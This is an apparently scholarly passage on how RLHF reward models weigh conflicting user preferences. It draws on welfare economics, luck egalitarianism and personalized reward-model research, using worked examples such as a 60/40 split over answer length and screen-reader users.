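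Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, explain why a common scale doesn't make ratings comparable. On a scale from 0 to 100, one annotator may give only scores between 0 and 10 and another only scores between 90 and 100. Converting ratings to z-scores, a form of variance normalization, doesn't necessarily solve this, because ratings need not follow a normal distribution. It also removes differences in strength of preference, since an annotator who found every answer about equally good ends up with the same spread of scores as one who found half of them useless.

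Ratings can be proved comparable if everyone agrees which outcomes are best and worst and gives those outcomes the same two numbers. That may work in machine translation, where developers can show every annotator a correct translation and a hopeless one. It cannot work when people are split 60 to 40 over which answer is best, because the proof assumes they agree on that.

Coarse rating scales add errors even when all the ratings come from one person. Suppose a user's true utilities run from 0 to 5 and she rounds them up to a whole number of stars. System X always gives her 2.9. System Y gives her 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half, for an average of 2.6. She gives X 3 stars and Y an average of 3.5, so the system she likes less gets the higher average rating.

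Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking each annotator how likely they are to prefer one system's output to another's. When they tested this on stories by GPT-3 models and human writers, it recovered all five of the rankings they expected, while five-point ratings recovered two. The probabilities are easy to average only because they all run from 0 to 1, a shared scale that gives people equal influence and doesn't measure who cares more.

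Graded labels are a lighter alternative. The developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, asked annotators whether the chosen answer was significantly or only slightly better, and used a larger margin, m, for stronger preferences:

penalty = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Using a larger margin for strong preferences therefore makes training push the two scores further apart. But "significantly better" may mean different things to different annotators, even if nobody exaggerates.

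Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, instead set the margin by agreement among repeated judgments. They had a language model judge each pair ten times, and used a margin of 1 if all ten judgments matched and 0 if they split evenly. For 150 pairs, three people then estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On 50 pairs from datasets not used in training, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.38 to 0.49. On the 25 pairs from PRISM, it rose from 0.47 to 0.66. Both samples are very small.

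Agreement measures how many people would choose an answer, so it can be high even when nobody cares much. If a hundred users all slightly preferred A, the margin (the share who prefer A minus the share who prefer B) would be 1. If 60 strongly preferred A and 40 strongly preferred B, it would be only 0.2. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that people agree mainly when one answer is clearly better than the other. In their data, 22 people unanimously preferred one summary of a post to another, but this may only mean that the other was badly written.

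Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compared several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 paid workers judged pairs of answers and labelled each preference as clear or slight. Their method ranks comparisons by apparent strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger differences in score. Ranking by agreement between annotators improved accuracy on a separate test by 3 percentage points, while ranking by stated strength improved it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

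When Kaufmann and colleagues used the strength labels, they ranked each person's comparisons separately. For example, Ann's clear preferences would rank above her slight ones but would not be ranked against Bob's. This avoids the problem of different scales, but it also means the method can't compare the strength of Ann's preferences with Bob's.

### How long people take to choose

People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. The drift, v, is the difference in utility between the options. The boundary, b, measures caution, because a cautious person waits for more evidence. The chance of picking the better option is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry model with 2b in place of β.

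Response times could therefore separate Ann, who is careful, from Cara, who feels strongly.

| User | Utility gap (v) | Caution (b) | Picks her or his favourite | Average time, in the model's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Cara | 3 | 0.5 | 95% | 0.15 |

Ann and Cara make the same choices, but Ann takes nine times as long. With enough timed choices from each user, developers could estimate caution and utility separately.

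Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that the average preference can be recovered from choices and response times together, even if each anonymous user makes only one choice. This avoids the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for choices alone. In tests on simulated data and on real choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, the estimates were about as good as if the boundary had been known. Estimates from choices alone stopped improving once they reached a fixed error.

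But Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same boundary, which they acknowledge means assuming a common β. If some people are more cautious than others, Ann's slowness will look like indifference, and a method that relies on her response times may give her too little influence, whereas the one that relied on her choices gave her too much. Estimating each person's boundary separately would fix this, but it requires assuming that everyone has the same amount of noise, because doubling Ann's drift, boundary and noise together would leave her choices and times unchanged.

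Response times also depend on things other than preference. Long answers take longer to read, and a blind user has to wait for her software to read them aloud, so she could seem hesitant when she had no doubt. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for processing time. In the MultiPref data, Kaufmann and colleagues found response times useless as a signal of strength, possibly because the recorded times included filling in labels and justifications. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, though collecting them would take little effort.

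### When a rough comparison is enough

Developers may not need to know exactly how one user's utility compares with another's. Most people would agree that the Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned, even if they couldn't say how much more. Amartya Sen suggested allowing a range of possible weights for each person's utility and drawing a conclusion only when every weight in the range supports it.

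In the 60/40 example, the 40 have a total of 240 points at stake and the 60 have 120, so B wins if a point for one of the 40 is worth more than half a point for one of the 60. If carefulness alone could distort the comparison by a factor of three, as it did for Ann and Bob, developers can't be confident that B is better. But if each of the 60 had a gap of only 0.2, their total would be 12, and B would win unless a point for one of the 40 was worth less than a twentieth of a point for one of the 60.

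Outside evidence can narrow the range. Developers can check whether a screen reader can read a table correctly, or whether people who get the short answer complete their task. Such evidence can also help identify who is worst off, which can't be inferred from repeated choices or response times.

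## Whether feedback can show which preferences were chosen

Repeated comparisons can show how strongly someone holds a preference, but not how she came to hold it. Even if developers could measure intensity, and knew that each of the 40 had three times as much at stake as each of the 60, they wouldn't know whether the 40 were blind, had taught themselves to love elaborate prose, or had grown up with full explanations. Luck egalitarians need this information, though utilitarians and supporters of equal influence do not.

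### What developers would have to find out

Steve taught himself to like steak before its price rose. To judge a case like his, Knight says, we need to know whether the person cultivated the taste, what it cost to satisfy at the time, whether they could have foreseen the price rise, and whether they can still change back. On Cohen's later view, we also need to know whether they identified with the taste before they had it. Someone may pick up a taste without caring about it and grow attached to it afterwards. Knight argues that this later attachment doesn't excuse them, because they could have avoided the taste without going against their own values. So even if developers could tell how users feel about their tastes today, they would still not know whether users identified with those tastes before acquiring them, which matters most.

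A long record of one person's choices would help a little. If her gap rose from 0 to 6 over six months, developers could see that the taste was new. They could also look up what the default answer was at the time and what they had told users about it, which would help them judge whether she could have foreseen the cost. But the record might look the same whether she had lost her sight during those six months or had been practising to become a connoisseur. And if her gap was already 6 on her first day, the record wouldn't show how it arose.

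Developers could test whether someone can give up a taste for long answers by withholding them for a month. If her gap fell from 6 to 1, she might have adapted easily, or she might have stopped hoping for anything better. To test how well blind users cope, developers would have to take away answers they need.

Asking users which tastes they chose would often give unreliable answers. If chosen tastes counted for less, connoisseurs would have a reason to say they grew up with theirs, and developers could rarely check. Many honest users wouldn't know whether they had chosen their tastes.

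### Comparing people within a type

In *Equality of opportunity* (2002), the economist John Roemer describes a method of his that avoids investigating individuals. He assumes that how well someone does depends on her circumstances, her effort and the policy in force. Circumstances are whatever society decides not to hold her responsible for, such as her parents' income. Effort covers everything else about her, including preferences that society does hold her responsible for. People with the same circumstances form a type.

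Effort depends partly on circumstances. Children in badly funded schools leave school earlier, on average, than children in well funded ones. Roemer therefore measures a person's effort by her rank within her type. Suppose effort in an advantaged type is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and in a disadvantaged type from 0.25 to 1.25. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged type but higher than only a quarter of those in the advantaged type. Roemer would compare the disadvantaged person at 1.25 with the person at the top of the advantaged type, whose effort is 2.

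To apply this to a chatbot, suppose it gives short answers to five screen-reader users and five sighted users, who all prefer long ones. Suppose too that long answers would make everyone equally well off, so each user's gap is how much worse off she is with short answers. The average gap is 5 for the screen-reader users and 2 for the sighted users.

| Rank within type | Gap, screen-reader users | Gap, sighted users | Difference |
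|---|---|---|---|
| Least demanding | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fourth | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Most demanding | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The screen-reader user is 3 units worse off at every rank, and Roemer's method compensates her for those 3 units. It holds users responsible for the differences within each column. A screen-reader user and a sighted user who both have a gap of 4 would make the same choices, but only the screen-reader user would get the 3 units of help. Developers don't have to ask either user how she came by her taste to apply the method.

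The policy that Roemer favours maximizes

the average, over all ranks, of the outcome for the worst-off type at that rank

Suppose the developers can divide 15 units of improvement among the ten users. Under this formula each screen-reader user gets 3, and the two types then match at every rank. If the developers instead helped the worst-off individuals, they would spread the 15 units over seven people, two of them sighted, and leave each of the seven about 2.4 short. Utilitarians wouldn't mind who got the units, provided each unit did the same amount of good. Roemer describes his approach as egalitarian about differences that come from circumstances and utilitarian about differences from effort.

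Roemer's method adds protection for people in bad circumstances, but it doesn't reduce the influence of preferences that people chose. If developers put all users into one type, there is no worst-off type to protect, and the formula becomes ordinary utilitarianism. In the 60/40 example, the connoisseurs' gaps would then count in full and B would win.

### Who draws the types

The results depend heavily on which circumstances define a type. Suppose the two sighted users with gaps of 3 and 4 grew up with full explanations. If the developers count upbringing as a circumstance, these two form a new type with an average gap of 3.5, and the other three sighted users have an average of 1. Although nobody's preferences have changed, the average shortfall compared with those three is now 4 for the screen-reader users, up from 3, and 2.5 for the two who grew up with full explanations.

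If the developers treated every user as a separate type, they would attribute all shortfalls to circumstances and try to equalize welfare, whereas if they put all users in one type, they would compensate nobody.

Roemer acknowledges that any circumstance the types leave out counts as effort. He calls this a politically conservative assumption because it makes the policy less generous to disadvantaged people than it should be. He also concedes that the method doesn't separate effort from luck. The screen-reader user with a gap of 7 might be fussy, or her software might be old and handle punctuation badly. Either way, the method counts the 2 units by which her gap exceeds her type's average as her responsibility.

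In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer has the researcher choose which circumstances are important and divide society into types based on them. In a 1993 article, he had proposed that societies decide democratically what people are responsible for. For a chatbot, the developer would probably make the choice unless someone else insisted on making it. A company that had to pay for the compensation would have a reason to recognize few circumstances, so a panel of users or a regulator might be a better judge.

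Rank may not measure responsibility at all. In *Effort as Responsibility*, Jenkins argues that the comparisons within and between types undermine Roemer's claim to be measuring responsible action. The screen-reader user with a gap of 5 is in the middle of her type. If the two less demanding users each developed a gap of 8, she would become the least demanding of the five, and the method would credit her with more effort even though she had done nothing differently. I think the ranks are better understood as a rough way to avoid blaming people for their circumstances than as a measure of what anyone deserves.

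### Types in machine learning

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applies Roemer's ideas to programs that make predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan. It treats the program as the policy and divides a person's features into those she is accountable for and those she isn't. It leaves experts and the people affected to decide which features belong in each group.

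They illustrate ranking within a type with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. If gender counts as circumstance and education as effort, Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men. Equal opportunity in Roemer's sense therefore gives Alice and Ben the same prospects, and may give Bob a less desirable job than Alice despite his having as much education.

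Heidari and colleagues show that common statistical tests of fairness involve hidden moral assumptions. One such test, equality of odds, requires a program to make each kind of error at the same rate for every group. For instance, among people who would repay a loan, the program should wrongly reject the same share of each group. The test amounts to a form of equal opportunity only if everyone who would repay is equally accountable for repaying, and everyone who would default is equally accountable for defaulting. This may be false if past injustice made it harder for some people to repay.

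Heidari and colleagues also propose measuring the average utility of the worst-off group. A developer would maximize this while keeping prediction errors below a limit. They tested the approach on data about crime in 1,994 US communities and compared it with an earlier method that evens out errors between groups. The earlier method soon achieved equal errors but did very badly on the average utility of the disadvantaged group. Because they made up the utility functions for illustration, the result shows only that this can happen, and not how such programs affect real neighbourhoods.

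Their measure no longer compares people rank by rank. It resembles MaxMin-RLHF, which also protects the worst-off group but infers the groups from people's choices. Blind users, connoisseurs and users who grew up with long answers would therefore all be placed in the same group. If developers grouped people by circumstance instead, they would be using a formula that Roemer lists as an acceptable alternative to his own, but they would need to know each person's circumstances as well as her choices.

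### When compensation and neutrality conflict

Even developers who knew everyone's circumstances and choices could be unable to satisfy two principles that seem to follow from luck egalitarianism. The first, full compensation, is that circumstances should make no difference to how people end up. The second, neutrality, is that people should receive the gains and bear the losses from their own choices. In *Redistribution and compensation*, Fleurbaey and Bossert (1996) study ways of redistributing income that try to respect both principles and find that this is often impossible.

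A small case from *Responsibility and Redistribution* (Tungodden, 2001) shows the conflict. Two people differ in talent, which they can't control, and each can make a high or a low effort. Their incomes before tax are as follows:

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| More talented person | 100 | 20 |
| Less talented person | 70 | 0 |

If both make a low effort, full compensation means sharing the total of 20 equally, so each gets 10. Suppose the less talented person then works hard and earns 70 more. By neutrality she keeps all of it and has 80. The more talented person then works hard too and earns 80 more, which he also keeps. Both are now making a high effort, but he has 90 and she has 80, whereas full compensation would give them 85 each.

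There would be no conflict if the less talented person could earn 80 by working hard. Effort would then add 80 for either of them, and both would end up with 90. In general, the two principles are compatible only if a given increase in effort adds the same amount whatever a person's talent.

The screen-reader users in the table met this condition, since they were 3 units worse off at every rank. Suppose instead that their gaps are 2, 3.5, 5, 6.5 and 8. The average is still 5, but they are now 2 units worse off than the sighted users at the lowest rank and 4 units worse off at the highest. Under full compensation, the most demanding screen-reader user gets 4 units of help and the least demanding gets 2. Under neutrality they all get 3, because they have the same disability and differ only in what they are responsible for. That leaves the most demanding screen-reader user 1 unit worse off than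 her sighted counterpart, and the least demanding 1 unit better off than hers.

So the dispute over intense preferences also arises among people of the same type. *Compensation and Responsibility* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2006) describes a similar case, in which people with the same handicap disagree about how serious it is. Full compensation gives a large transfer to those who think it serious and a small one to those who think it mild. One may object that society should assess the handicap once and give everyone who has it the same help.

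Tungodden thinks the conflict comes partly from asking people to take responsibility for too much. Working hard earns the more talented person 80 more, but it would have earned him only 70 more without his talent. Tungodden suggests holding him responsible for the 70 and sharing the other 10. If both people work hard, each then gets 85. If only the more talented person does, he gets 85 and the other gets 15, so she gains 5 from work she didn't do. This seems a reasonable compromise, but Tungodden proves that it fails if one level of talent adds more to the first stretch of effort and another level adds more to the next.

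Neutrality is also only one way to treat differences for which people are responsible. Fleurbaey and Maniquet imagine a population in which each person's welfare is the sum of her resources and her social background, multiplied by her effort. Background and effort each take the value 1 or 3, independently, and there are 4 units of resources per person. A neutral policy gives more resources to people with a poor background and ignores effort. Welfare is then 6 for people who make a low effort and 18 for those who make a high effort, whatever their background. A second policy also compensates fully for background but gives more resources to people who make a high effort, because they get more welfare from each unit. Welfare is then 3 for low effort and 27 for high effort, and the average rises from 12 to 15.

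Both policies remove the effect of background, so a luck egalitarian needs some other reason to choose between them. Fleurbaey and Maniquet call the idea behind the first policy "natural reward" and the idea behind the second "utilitarian reward". They note that philosophers in this debate seem never to have explicitly defended giving people extra resources because they use them well. Roemer's formula is based on utilitarian reward, so it counts strong preferences in full when everyone is of the same type.

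### The indignity of being asked

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected in 1999 that luck egalitarianism is disrespectful. In her view, it bases people's claims to help on their inferiority to others and so expresses a demeaning pity for them. She thought it also requires officials to make intrusive, moralizing judgments about how people have lived and to abandon those they find at fault. Someone who takes a dangerous job or lives where earthquakes are common might have no claim to help after an accident or an earthquake.

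Jonathan Wolff added that claimants may have to reveal things that shame them. When jobs are plentiful, a person who asks for unemployment benefit because she can't find work has to convince officials that nobody wants her skills, and she may have to admit it to herself for the first time.

A chatbot company could repeat these mistakes with a form that asks users whether a disability, a poor education or a personal choice explains why they want longer answers. People who needed the help could reasonably resent the form, and some would accept a worse service to avoid filling it in. Roemer's method is less intrusive because it requires information only about circumstances, but an illness or a parent's lack of schooling can be as private as a choice. Developers could spare users the question by detecting screen readers automatically, but they would then learn about people's disabilities without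 being told.

Cohen had already discussed intrusion in 1989. He imagines an official from the Ministry of Equality coming to the door and asking whether the householder is unusually happy today. He agrees that such surveillance could be intolerable, but thinks this is no objection to his account of equality, because he claims only that people should be as equal as possible within whatever limits other values set. He treats intrusion as a reason to limit how far we pursue equality, for the sake of a value such as privacy or family life, rather than as evidence that his theory equalizes the wrong thing.

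His reply answers the complaint about intrusion. Developers could agree with him about what would be fair, but decide that the questions were too invasive and accept some unfairness to protect privacy. But his reply doesn't fully answer Anderson, who thinks that equality consists in people relating to one another as equals. If she is right, a policy of pitying some users and lecturing others fails as a form of equality, even if it protects their privacy.

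Many people distinguish luck from choice when they know the facts. In *Just Luck* (2013), Cappelen, Konow and colleagues had participants choose between safe and risky payments, then put them into pairs. People with no money at stake were among those who decided how to divide each pair's earnings. Most favoured some redistribution once the results were known. Many also treated inequalities due to luck, such as between a winning and a losing gambler, differently from inequalities due to choice, such as between a gambler and someone who had played safe.

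This gives luck egalitarians only partial support. A losing gambler has suffered option luck, since she could have taken the safe payment. On a strict version of the view, others owe her nothing, so people who would help her anyway would give her more than it requires. Everyone who divided the money also knew who had gambled, whereas developers looking at feedback don't know which people chose their tastes.

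### People who have learned to want little

Some strong preferences may result from choice and so might deserve less weight. Weak preferences raise the opposite problem, because people in hardship may come to want little. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Jon Elster compared people who have them to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen similarly argued that people in lasting poverty may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and so seem less deprived than they are.

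Suppose the 40 are blind and start with a gap of 6. After years of unusable answers they stop expecting anything better, and their gap falls to 2.5. The average user now prefers A by 0.2, so developers who count intensity in full would switch from B to A. The blind users would lose the long answers because bad service had lowered their gap, so a low gap can result from bad luck, just as an expensive taste can.

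Utilitarians have a related problem even when nobody's preferences have adapted. Fleurbaey and Maniquet recount a point that Sen and the economist Kenneth Arrow made in the early 1970s. If a person with a handicap gets less welfare than others from each extra unit of income, maximizing total welfare gives her less income than people who are already better off. To prevent this, Sen proposed the axiom that if one person has less welfare than another at every level of income, the best distribution must not give her less income.

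Roemer's method handles some of this well. He ranks people within their type because he thinks circumstances largely determine beliefs and preferences, so a whole group's low ambitions don't count against its members. But the method would fail too if developers used people's gaps to measure how badly off they were. In the example with ten users, if resignation reduced the screen-reader users' average gap from 5 to 2, the types' average gaps would be equal.

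The remedy is to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on people's expectations. Roemer allows the outcome to be income, life expectancy or earning capacity instead of welfare. Developers could use the share of tasks that people complete with the model's help. If screen-reader users completed 60 percent of their tasks and sighted users 90 percent, the difference would remain even if the screen-reader users didn't mind it.

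Elster distinguished preferences that adapt without a person noticing from those that she deliberately changes to fit what she can have. A user who has decided to be content with short answers may not want developers to treat her contentment as a problem. Other users never cared about length. Both kinds of user could have the same small gap as someone who has given up, so developers who overruled it would sometimes force help on people who had no use for it.

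## What changes when users need not share one model

The 60 and the 40 are in conflict because the model has to give all of them the same answer. If it could give different users different answers, the 60 would get the short answer, A, and the 40 would get the long one, B. The average user would then do 1.8 better than with a coin toss, compared with 0.6 if the model always gives B. Developers wouldn't need to weigh a gap of 6 against a gap of 2, or find out whether the 40 are blind or connoisseurs.

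The simplest way to adapt a model to each user is to offer a setting for answer length. But people's preferences differ in more ways than a menu can list, and many users never open the settings. So researchers have looked for ways to infer what a user wants from a few of her choices.

### How a personalized reward model works

A personalized reward model has an extra input that describes the user, so it can score the same answer high for one person and low for another. In variational preference learning, a method from Poddar, Wan and colleagues' *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), this input is a short list of numbers, z, whose meanings nobody decides in advance. The method has five steps.

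1. Each user compares several pairs of answers.
2. A neural network called the encoder converts her choices into an estimate of z. A few choices leave some doubt, so the estimate is a range of likely values.
3. The reward model scores answers using z, so the chance that she picks y₁ over y₂ becomes σ(r(y₁, z) − r(y₂, z)).
4. Developers train the encoder and the reward model together to predict each user's choices. A penalty keeps the estimates of z close to a standard bell curve, which discourages the encoder from memorizing individuals.
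5. Developers then train the AI system to produce high-scoring answers for many different values of z. When a new user arrives, she makes a few comparisons, the encoder estimates her z, and the system adapts to her without further training.

In the 60/40 example, z could be a single number for how much someone likes long answers. One comparison would identify nearly all of the 40, but it would misplace 12 percent of the 60, because they pick B 12 percent of the time. Using the majority of three comparisons would cut this error to 4 percent. People with mild preferences are harder to place, but they lose less when the system misplaces them.

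Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. In most of the tests, each user always preferred the answer that scored higher on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The researchers dropped pairs on which all the users agreed, so an ordinary reward model could do little better than chance.

| What the simulated users disagreed about | Ordinary reward model | Personalized reward model |
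|---|---|---|
| Two users, which pets they prefer | 63% | 100% |
| Two users, helpfulness or honesty | 50% | 75% |
| The same two users, with a larger language model | 47% | 76% |
| Four users, each with a different quality | 53% | 61% |

The personalized model still predicted choices better when a quarter of a user's answers to the initial questions were wrong, but these tests measured only prediction. Poddar and colleagues used the scores to train systems for simulated robot tasks, but not to train a chatbot.

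Later results are less encouraging. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model can learn to ignore z. They detected this by reversing all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A working encoder gave the two users roughly opposite values of z, while a failed one gave them the same value. If the reward model ignores z, the system is back to using a single reward model for everybody, though its developers may still believe they are serving minorities. To prevent this, they train the encoder to give opposite users opposite values of z.

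*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of good answers, only one of which met a particular person's needs. Variational preference learning picked the right answer 58 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the subject. It did slightly worse than an ordinary reward model on arts questions and 6 to 10 percentage points better on the other two subjects. The test may understate what the method can do, because there was only one question per user and Ma and colleagues had to adapt the method.

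Personalization doesn't completely remove the problem of weighing users against each other, because one network still has to learn to serve them all. Poddar and colleagues found that scores varied widely in scale across values of z, which made training harder. They replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to others. This preserves each user's ranking but puts everyone's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, as normalization does. Without this change, users with larger scores would presumably have more influence on what the network learned.

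### Using groups instead of individuals

Developers may know which groups a user belongs to even if they have recorded few of her choices. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this information to train a single policy from one comparison per user. The groups can overlap, as when a user is both blind and over 45. Training a separate policy for every combination would be impractical, since 20 groups have over a million possible combinations.

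The method instead keeps one set of answer probabilities for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the probabilities for her groups, and she compares two answers. The method then uses her choice to adjust the probabilities for all of her groups. The final policy averages the mixtures from every stage of training.

Nash learning limits distortion for the population as a whole. Brodkey and colleagues prove that their method gives every group the same limit, measured against the best fixed mix of answers for that group. How much this helps depends on the groups. If older and younger users both split 60 to 40, knowing someone's age doesn't help. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, as blind users might, that group's loss can be close to zero.

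They tested the method on 3,369 people who had rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They simulated one comparison from each person in the training set, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. They then used other people's ratings to measure how well the policy served six groups: everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people who rated their coffee expertise between 1 and 4, parents, and people who worked from home.

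| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Policy that depends on groups | 1.08 |
| Each coffee equally often, with no training | 1.12 |
| One policy for everyone, trained the same way | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.08 means the group got about 93 percent of the best achievable average utility, compared with 78 percent at 1.28. Both methods that learned one policy for everyone raised average welfare, but they did worse for the worst-served group than no training. Their policies seem to have shifted towards coffees that most people liked and away from those that some groups preferred.

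The improvement over no training is small, and the test has other limits. Brodkey and colleagues treat each step on the rating scale as worth the same to everyone and the lowest rating as worth zero, so they assume the very comparisons between people that are in dispute. They had already explored the data, and they chose some groups because they disagreed with the majority. They didn't compare their method with others that use group membership. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than writing an answer. In a second test, on six explanations of why the sky is blue, distortion was 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.07 with their method, but the ratings came from a language model playing 16 different characters.

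### What users still have to share

A model has to answer new users before it has any information about them. Without that information, variational preference learning does about as well as an ordinary reward model. In the coffee test, people who hadn't reported an attribute were left out of the groups based on it, and some may have belonged only to the group that included everyone. The 60/40 conflict therefore returns for unknown users, although they can avoid it by changing a setting.

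If each user loses 0.1 by changing the setting, the 40 who prefer B lose a total of 4 when the default is A, and the 60 who prefer A lose a total of 6 when the default is B. The size of the gaps no longer matters, so A is the better default. But if the 40 are blind and the menu is so hard to use with a screen reader that they lose 5 each by changing the setting, they lose 200 when the default is A, and B is much better. Anyone who starts with the option she doesn't prefer and never finds the setting loses her whole gap.

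Some answers also affect people who didn't ask for them. Suppose one of the 40 has the model write a long email to ten colleagues, each of whom prefers short emails by a gap of 2. She gains 6 and they lose 20 in total. Giving her a personal model makes this more likely, because that model has learned what she likes to read, not what her colleagues like to read. Software that books appointments or spends shared money for a user raises the same problem.

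The same limit can affect users unequally. Brodkey and colleagues cap how far each user's mix of answers, π, can drift from the starting model, π₀, measured by the average of log(π/π₀), which ordinary training penalizes. In the coffee test the cap was 0.5, so nobody could get a favourite coffee more than about 73 percent of the time. With two answers and the same cap, a user can get her favourite up to 95 percent of the time if the starting model gives it half the time, but at most 22 percent of the time if the starting model gives it only 1 percent of the time.

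Unusual preferences are also harder to learn. If a million users supply one comparison each, a group with 10 percent of the users supplies 100,000 comparisons and a group with 0.1 percent supplies 1,000. The main part of Brodkey and colleagues' error limit is ten times as large for the smaller group. A good average can hide poor accuracy for a smaller group. A model that predicts the choices of the 60 correctly 90 percent of the time and those of the 40 only 60 percent of the time has an overall accuracy of 78 percent.

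In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024) tested models on judgments of public spaces in Montreal and on ratings of jokes, and found that accuracy varied between users. They propose reporting the error for the worst-served user as well as the average error. Several well-known feedback datasets don't record who supplied each label, so nobody can use them to check whether accuracy varies between users.

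Personalization also takes computing power. Developers can avoid retraining the language model by generating several answers and sending the one that scores highest for that user, an option that *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) mentions. But each reply then takes several times as much computation.

Users also give up some privacy. Stanford's course text points out that personalization needs data about individuals, which strict privacy methods are designed to hide. It suggests asking whether each use of the data fits the setting in which people shared it. For example, a blind user may want the model to remember that she needs descriptions, but not want the company to tell an insurer.

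### Who pays for an unusual preference

When users can get separate answers, the 40 no longer impose a loss on the 60. But long answers still take more computing power, and developers still have to collect data for a long-answer mode and test it. The preference can therefore remain expensive in the philosophers' sense, and its price still depends partly on what other people want, because the mode costs more per person when fewer people want it.

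Suppose the mode costs $1,200 a year, and the 40 people who want it are 20 blind users, 10 connoisseurs and 10 people who grew up with long answers. If they split the cost equally, each pays $30 a year. If only four people wanted the mode, each would pay $300.

- **Count intensity in full.** Utilitarians would build the mode if it did more good than spending the money elsewhere. To decide, they would have to know what a gap of 6 is worth in dollars. If the cost stayed the same however many people used the mode, they would avoid a fee that put anyone off. They might charge all 100 users $12, or charge more to those who would miss the money least.
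- **Leave the cost with the holder.** Dworkin's followers would charge the connoisseurs and those who grew up with long answers $30 each. If people would have insured fully against blindness, a premium of $6 from every user would cover the other $600.
- **Make good the costs that are bad luck.** On Cohen's 1989 view, everyone might pay $9 to cover the blind users and those who grew up with long answers, with the connoisseurs paying another $30 each. Arneson might give the second group only what it would cost them to adapt. On Cohen's later view, connoisseurs who think elaborate prose is valuable would pay nothing extra, so everyone would pay $12.
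- **Give everyone equal influence.** If the users voted, the 60 would probably refuse to pay for a mode they didn't want. If each user could instead direct $12 of the company's budget, the 40 would control $480 and be $720 short.

Dworkin's view is much easier to apply when users get separate answers, because developers can charge a connoisseur for her taste. They would still have to check which users are blind and, on Cohen's earlier view, which users chose their tastes.

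When users must still share one choice, developers could charge each person for the loss she imposes on others. Stanford's text describes one such rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Each person pays the best total value everyone else could have had without her, minus the total value they actually get, so no one can gain by exaggerating on her own.

Suppose each point of a gap is worth a dollar. If one user with a gap of 199 outweighs 99 users with gaps of 2, he pays $198 and is only $1 better off. But in the 60/40 example, each of the 40 pays nothing, because B would still win without that user. The rule takes nearly all of the utility monster's gain, but it charges nothing to a large group whose preferences leave others worse off only when combined. It also measures preferences by what people would pay, so rich users would seem to care more.

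### Preferences about other people's answers

Giving users separate answers doesn't end the conflict when people care about what other users receive. Suppose the 40 want jokes about a religion, and the 60 would never see the jokes but don't want anyone to have them. If each of the 40 has a gap of 6 and each of the 60 has a gap of 5, the totals are 240 for the jokes and 300 against. Even very weak objections can outweigh the 40 if enough people object, since a million people with a gap of 0.001 each would add up to 1,000.

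Dworkin would leave such external preferences out of the sum, and Rawls would not let the strength of a majority's objection decide what a minority may do. Luck egalitarians could apply Cohen's answer about religious guilt. The 60 may not have chosen to be offended, but they think the jokes deserve disapproval and wouldn't want to stop disapproving, so others probably don't owe them compensation. Under equal influence, the 40 get their jokes if each user votes only on the answers she gets, but the 60 win if everyone votes on what the model may tell anyone.

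Letting people decide about their own answers can also produce a result that everyone likes less than an available alternative. Amartya Sen showed this with an example about a book and two people, whom Stanford's text calls Prude and Lewd. Suppose that, instead of a book, there is an explicit story that the model can show to Prude, to Lewd or to nobody. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides for himself, Prude declines the story and Lewd reads it, even though both would prefer that Prude read it instead.

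I think it's more reasonable to give less weight to the agreement between Prude and Lewd than to conclude that developers should sometimes overrule people's choices about their own answers. The agreement exists only because each wants to control what the other reads. A developer who gives people separate answers has to accept that some users will dislike what others get.

Developers can still refuse to give users bomb-making instructions because of the danger to other people. A bomb-maker's neighbour has an interest in staying alive whatever she thinks of chatbots, so developers can protect her without counting anyone's disapproval. According to Stanford's text, a refusal to explain how to make a drug may protect the user, other people or both. Developers could let an adult user switch off a refusal that protects only her, but not one that protects other people.
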